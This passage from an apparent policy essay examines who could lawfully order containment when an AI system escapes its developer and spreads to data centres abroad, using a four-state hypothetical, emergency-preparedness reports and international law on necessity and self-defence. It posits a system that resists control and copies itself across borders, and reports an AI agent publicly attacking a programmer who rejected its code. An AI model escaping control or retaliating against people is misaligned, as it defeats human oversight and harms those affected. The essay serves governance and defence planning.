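The permanent members also have financial influence. In April 2026 the United States and China together owed about 88 per cent of the $6.34 billion in unpaid contributions to the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets, NDTV reports. Both made large payments in September.

These faults do not make an order to State C unlawful, but they affect how many people would see it as legitimate. One of them is a matter of fairness as well as image, because the rule can bind State C but never State A. That is hard to defend to the public in State C, especially if State A's developer caused the emergency. The Council's defenders can fairly answer that State D is still better off with one dangerous data centre disconnected than with none. The order would be easier to defend if State A accepted duties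 in the same text, such as handing over the developer's logs and consulting State D before any cut-off. State D could ask to speak at the meeting, and the Charter lets it consult the Council afterwards about economic damage from the measures, but it could not vote in either case.

A permanent member can also use its veto to keep a measure in place. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 with no end date. By the mid-1990s China, France and Russia wanted to ease them, but lifting them required a new decision, which the United States and Britain could block. The main sanctions lasted until May 2003. Under the time limit set out earlier, an order to disconnect State C's data centre would lapse unless the Council renewed it. A single permanent member could then veto renewal and end the shutdown too early, which is a real danger if copies are still running, but no single member could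 make the shutdown permanent.

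## Who would decide in an AI emergency, and when a state may act alone

If a permanent member vetoed an order against State C's data centre, or the Security Council had not yet met at hour 10, governments would have to rely on their own emergency plans. Researchers have proposed several such plans since 2025. Most describe in some detail what to switch off, but are vaguer about who may give the order and on what authority.

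### Who would get the power, and from whom

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them and prepare containment measures, and that governments agree on a shared definition of loss of control and consider mandatory reporting. Both should coordinate with the AI safety and security institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. But coordination doesn't settle whose view prevails if State A's developer wants to wait and its institute wants to shut the system down.

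Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, come closer to naming a decision-maker. They compared the responses to three crises:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** Central banks and finance ministries already existed and used emergency powers quickly. Poorer countries that suffered from the crisis had little influence on the rules that followed.
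- **WannaCry, 2017.** This malicious software encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the response because others trusted its expertise.
- **COVID-19.** WHO could not enforce anything, experts became politically controversial, and governments improvised separately.

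They conclude that power tends to concentrate among a few decision-makers during a crisis. If people accept those decision-makers as legitimate, decisions can be quick, but if people contest their legitimacy, the response fragments or stalls.

That claim is plausible, but three hand-picked cases cannot prove it, and WannaCry fits it awkwardly. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. An independent researcher stopped the software from spreading by buying an internet domain name that was for sale, which required no authority over anyone. An AI emergency may also have remedies that nobody needs permission to use, and it would be sensible to look for those first.

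Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their AI institutes formal crisis mandates in advance, and the money to carry them out. They also propose national emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions and remain subject to courts and democratic scrutiny. Because these powers would come from national law, State A's institute could order the developer to hand over its logs but would have no authority in State C. They suggest that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting international rules if it harms all the major powers equally. In the four-state example, the worst harm falls on State D, so even a disaster there might not lead to better rules.

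Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts containment measures by how much they disrupt:

| Class | What it involves | Who would approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Targeted steps that affect at most one data centre | Often the developer alone |
| 1 | Restrictions on groups of data centres, networks or robots | Higher officials, with international coordination |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure | The highest political level |

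For a system that actively resists control, officials would move up this ladder one step at a time, with each step needing approval from a higher level. That is a good principle, because people with wider responsibilities should approve the measures that harm more bystanders. But the ladder stops at the top of a national government. Disconnecting data centres in States B and C would be at least Class 1, and no official has authority over both countries. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves geopolitics aside, but notes that containing a system that has spread worldwide will take either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

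For accidents, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. People would still make the decision, but months earlier, when they choose the threshold. That would help State D, which could take part. But a badly chosen threshold could disconnect State D's hospitals over a false alarm before anyone had time to object.

China has gone further than most countries in placing AI within its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A separate law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a government standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative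 AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues think China still needs better ways to prevent catastrophes, because most of its AI rules deal with content and ordinary security.

Within China, if an emergency crosses the boundary between two localities, the government above both takes charge. That rule cannot settle who decides between States A and C, because they have no government above them.

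Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that no single actor has authority over everything an AI crisis would affect. The paper proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file advance plans for what they would do if certain events occurred. Each could learn what the others intended, but none would gain power over another. State D might learn years in advance that State A planned to cut off its cloud services, and so have time to object. However, State D would need access to the plan, and Mengesha would allow the authority running the registry to restrict who sees the filings.

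### Eight criteria for raising the alarm

Before anyone can use emergency powers, somebody has to decide that an incident is serious enough. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for this and tries them on ten incidents, with three possible outcomes. Five incidents came out as "escalate", which means that they need international coordination; two as "alert", which means that other countries should receive information or support; and three as "discard", which means that no international response is necessary.

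| Criterion | Question | Answer in the four-state example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes, but at first only the developer knows |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for instance because it is military? | No, unless State A's military runs the system |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Has a developer lost control, have a model's files leaked, or has AI helped with a weapon of mass destruction? | Yes, at hour 0 |
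| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Perhaps, if the developer had earlier escapes |
| 5a. Kind of harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | Not at hour 0, but certainly by hour 48 |
| 5b. Severity | Does the harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Probably by hour 48 |
| 6. Spread | Does containment require international coordination? | Yes, from hour 6 |
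| 7. Irreversible harm | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | Possibly, if the system destroys records that other countries use |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? | Only if the developer regains control in time |

In the example, the third criterion triggers escalation at hour 0, before the system has harmed anyone. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) justifies this early trigger by arguing that there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the escape to the harm. This improves on the EU and Californian rules, which mostly require confirmed harm.

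Only the developer can apply the third criterion at hour 0, which is the criteria's weak point. Gomez and colleagues found that developers usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to report it, which they consider an argument for mandatory reporting. If State D applied the same criteria at hour 48, it might not get past the first, because its officials would see failing hospital computers without knowing that an AI system was responsible. The trials illustrate this risk. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India was classed as "discard", and nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In the one incident classed under loss of control, an AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. That incident produced only an alert, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. The researchers applied their own criteria to a small sample,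 and they accept that other assessors might have reached different results.

Even a perfect trigger would determine only when to escalate. If it signalled "escalate" at hour 0, the developer's staff would still need to know which foreign office to call, and whoever received the call would still need the right to order a shutdown. Gomez and colleagues present their work as an aid to deliberation by "legitimate decision-makers" but do not say who those are.

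The Grok affair suggests that this gap matters in practice. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. That incident qualifies for escalation under the eight criteria. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, considers it an easy case because child sexual abuse material is not protected expression anywhere, but argues that the global response still failed. California's attorney general invoked state law but was "one voice among many". An agreement on escalation should therefore name a recipient for each outcome and specify what that recipient may do, even if that is only to convene a call.

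### What the plea of necessity can excuse

Suppose at hour 10 no such agreement exists, State C has refused to act, and State A's security agency can disable the data centre remotely. Many governments would regard doing so as a breach of State C's sovereignty, although Britain denies that a separate rule of sovereignty forbids every such intrusion. State A would probably answer that it had no choice.

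International law calls this the plea of necessity. Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state may invoke it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The act protects an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
2. It is the only way to do so.
3. It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the broken obligation was owed, or of the international community as a whole.
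4. The state has not contributed to the situation.
5. The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.

The leading case on necessity concerns the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dam project on the Danube, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build together. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and the river's wildlife, and it later pleaded necessity. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that the plea exists in customary law and that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest. It rejected the plea because the dangers were still uncertain, Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and Hungary had helped cause the situation. The court added that a state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

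Britain's response to an oil spill thirty years earlier came closer to success. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. Attempts to save the ship failed, and ten days after the grounding British aircraft began bombing the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification, but no government protested. Britain's position was much easier than State A's, because the wreck was abandoned at sea and nobody else depended on it for medical care.

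The peril must be **grave and imminent**, and a state must establish it with evidence, not merely show that it is possible. State A could easily do this by hour 48. At hour 6, the copies are running abroad but have harmed nobody, so State A would have to rely on a forecast from its own developer. The ICJ said in the Danube case that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to happen. State A could therefore act before the harm began, but it would need good evidence that the harm was coming, preferably from reviewers independent of the developer.

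The plea fails if another lawful method was available, even a slower or more expensive one. According to the Commission's commentary, the alternatives include cooperation with other states. State A could show its evidence to State C's engineers, ask the cloud company to switch off its own machines, or ask other governments to block traffic from the data centre at their borders. Trying these alternatives strengthens State A's legal position, but the delay makes its operation less likely to work.

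The third condition matters most for State D. Losing one data centre for a day might not seriously impair an essential interest of State C, unless State C's own hospitals or banks run on those machines. Losing hospital services would certainly impair an essential interest of State D. Formally, though, the condition protects State D only if the operation also breaks an obligation that State A owes to State D. State D would argue that the operation does, because every state must take care not to cause serious harm abroad from its own territory. If a court agreed, it could excuse the operation with respect to State C and still hold State A responsible to State D.

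**No contribution to the danger.** This may be the hardest condition for State A to meet. The developer's conduct is not automatically attributed to State A, and the commentary rules out the plea only if the state's own contribution was substantial rather than incidental. But the plea would probably fail if State A's officials had commissioned the test that went wrong or had ignored repeated warnings about the developer. Lawyers could disagree about cases in between, as arbitration tribunals did about Argentina's economic collapse of 2001. One held in 2005 that the government had contributed too much to plead necessity, and another found in 2006 that there was no serious proof of this.

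State D contributed nothing, so it would have the best plea of the four on this point, but it has no means of reaching the data centre.

A successful plea of necessity also protects State A only while the peril lasts, and State A may still have to pay compensation. Gruetzemacher recommends keeping containment in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, since relaxing it early could restart the event. State A could defend doing so while copies remained dangerous, but it could not leave State C's machines disabled for months as a precaution. Necessity also gives State A no authority over anyone in State C. State A would have a defence if State C sued, but State C's engineers would not have to obey an order from State A to keep the machines off.

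These conditions are strict because governments have abused the idea of necessity, though people who expect thousands of deaths may find such strictness absurd. When German troops invaded neutral Belgium in August 1914, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told parliament that "necessity knows no law" and promised to make good the wrong once Germany had reached its military goal. A government that fails one of the conditions can still act if it believes that inaction would be worse, but it would be breaking the law and would owe reparation. That is uncomfortable, but it gives the government a reason to be sure of its facts.

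### Consent, countermeasures and self-defence

State A could also rely on three other legal grounds, each of which depends on different facts.

| Ground | What State A would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Agreement from State C's government before the operation | State C denies that there is a problem |
| Countermeasures | An earlier breach by State C that injured State A | They do not excuse breaches of obligations to State D |
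| Self-defence | An armed attack | Nobody in State C directed the system |

State C's consent is the safest legal basis because it makes the operation lawful within the limits State C sets. State D's consent would remove its own complaint about the cut-off but would not authorise entry to a data centre in State C. The cloud company needs no permission from State A to disconnect its own machines, though it may have obligations under customer contracts and State C's law.

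A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop a breach. State C may commit such a breach if it learns that machines on its territory are harming other countries and does nothing. State A would normally have to demand action from State C, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it may first take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force and must be reversible as far as possible. State A also has to be one of the injured states. It remains disputed whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures for others.

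The Danube case shows that a state with a real grievance can still respond unlawfully. After Hungary abandoned the project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The ICJ held that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate, depriving Hungary of its fair share of a river that both countries used. Cloud services that several countries share raise a similar problem.

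An accusation can also make an emergency worse, particularly if it is mistaken. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends using a prearranged technical channel before publicly linking an incident to anyone abroad. Exchanging evidence privately would give State C a chance to change its position without appearing to give in.

Unless State C consents, self-defence is the only one of these grounds that can permit military force on its territory, and it fits the example badly. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence after an armed attack and requires the state to report to the Security Council immediately. State A or D might have a case if State C had launched the system deliberately and people had died, but the system escaped from a company in State A. In 2003 the ICJ rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran, partly because there was no evidence that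 mines laid in the Persian Gulf had been aimed at the United States. It would be even harder to argue that the escape was an attack by State C. States A and D could not rely on necessity instead, because it cannot excuse aggression.

### The case for a small group

A small group of capable states is more attractive than a single state because its members could share information, check one another's judgement and divide the work. The group might consist of the United States and China, of allied countries, or of the institutes that test AI models.

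The best argument for all three is speed. On 8 October 2008, as banks were failing, six central banks including the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank cut interest rates together. Each used its own legal power over its own currency, so they did not need a worldwide mandate. Where national law allowed it, states hosting copies of an AI system could similarly disconnect machines in their own territory at an agreed minute, so that the copies could not move from one country to the next. The cut-off would not reach State C, however, and it might still harm State D, just as the rate cuts affected borrowers in other countries.

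Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that allied countries form rapid-response teams of experts who could diagnose the problem, advise governments and help with containment. The teams would be based in the network of AI institutes, which began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, but without China. They consider this the most feasible starting point because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with leading developers. The teams would build on existing trust within groups such as the EU, the G7, ASEAN and the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement between five English-speaking countries.

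If a team like this, with experts from several countries, confirmed the developer's account at hour 8, State D would have more reason to believe it. But intelligence allies spy on states outside their alliance. If State C were one of those states, its officials might suspect, perhaps with good reason, that the team was an intelligence operation. State C would be more likely to admit experts from a country it trusts.

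The United States and China could achieve more than any institute because they can give orders to most of the leading developers. They also have the most serious conflict of interest, because if one of their companies caused the escape, they would decide how grave the danger was, which containment measure to use and how much harm State D should bear.

Supporters of small-group action may point to Kosovo. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, without the Security Council's approval, to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanian population. Belgium argued before the ICJ that necessity justified the bombing, but the court later found that it had no jurisdiction and never decided the point. An independent commission concluded in 2000 that the campaign had been "illegal but legitimate", because diplomacy had failed and the population was in grave danger. The commission's conclusion is still controversial,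 and it would be harder to apply to AI because NATO said it was responding to another government's violence, whereas State A and its allies might be responding to a danger that came from their own industry.

Barring the states that caused the danger would be a poor solution, since State A has the logs, the engineers and probably the fastest way to stop the copies. Separating the tasks makes more sense. State A's experts can say what a measure would do and carry it out, while State D's officials help decide whether their hospitals should bear the harm it causes. If those officials cannot answer in time, the group could choose the measure that spares the hospitals, unless waiting would clearly lead to more deaths.

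### Making a small group answer for what it does

Governments faced a similar problem after the Torrey Canyon oil spill, and in 1969 they adopted a convention that lets coastal states act on the high seas against ships that threaten them with serious oil pollution. Except in extreme urgency, a state must first consult the other states affected, especially the one whose flag the ship flies. It may also consult independent experts from a list kept for the purpose. Its measures must be proportionate, and it must pay for any damage they cause beyond what was reasonably necessary. Disputes can go to conciliation and then arbitration.

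An AI agreement could copy most of this, although states would be more reluctant to let foreigners intervene on their land than at sea. They might accept a version based on consent. Liberia, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered, agreed in 2004 that the United States could board Liberian ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. If Liberia does not answer a request within two hours, the United States may treat the silence as permission. A hosting state could similarly agree in advance that others may isolate certain machines if it does not respond. State C could still refuse, but it would have to answer within two hours and, ideally, give reasons. The two groups in State B could each sign without either recognising the other.

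The 1969 rule on compensation is less suitable, because it covers only excessive damage. If State A chose the least harmful measure and patients in State D died anyway, State D would receive nothing. It would be fairer to compensate State D for the whole loss, since its people would have suffered for the safety of everyone else. Payment after the event can be slow and incomplete. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and received three million in 1981. Developers could pay into a fund beforehand, as oil importers do for tanker spills, so that a hospital could buy generators or transfer patients without waiting for a court ruling.

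Compensation would also affect the decision. A group that expects to pay for every hour of disruption in State D has a reason to look for a narrower measure, but it might also hesitate too long. For that reason, a fund that spreads the cost among developers is probably better than making State A pay all of it.

People from outside the group should carry out the later review. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that once a crisis is over, either the network of AI institutes or the UN's scientific panel could examine what went wrong. The panel is the better choice, because the institutes would be reviewing themselves if their own teams had run the response. Governments would first have to widen the panel's mandate, which currently allows it only to assess existing research. The reviewers would need the developer's logs, the group's internal messages and State D's hospital records. States should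 promise access to these before a crisis, when none of them knows whether it will have something to hide.
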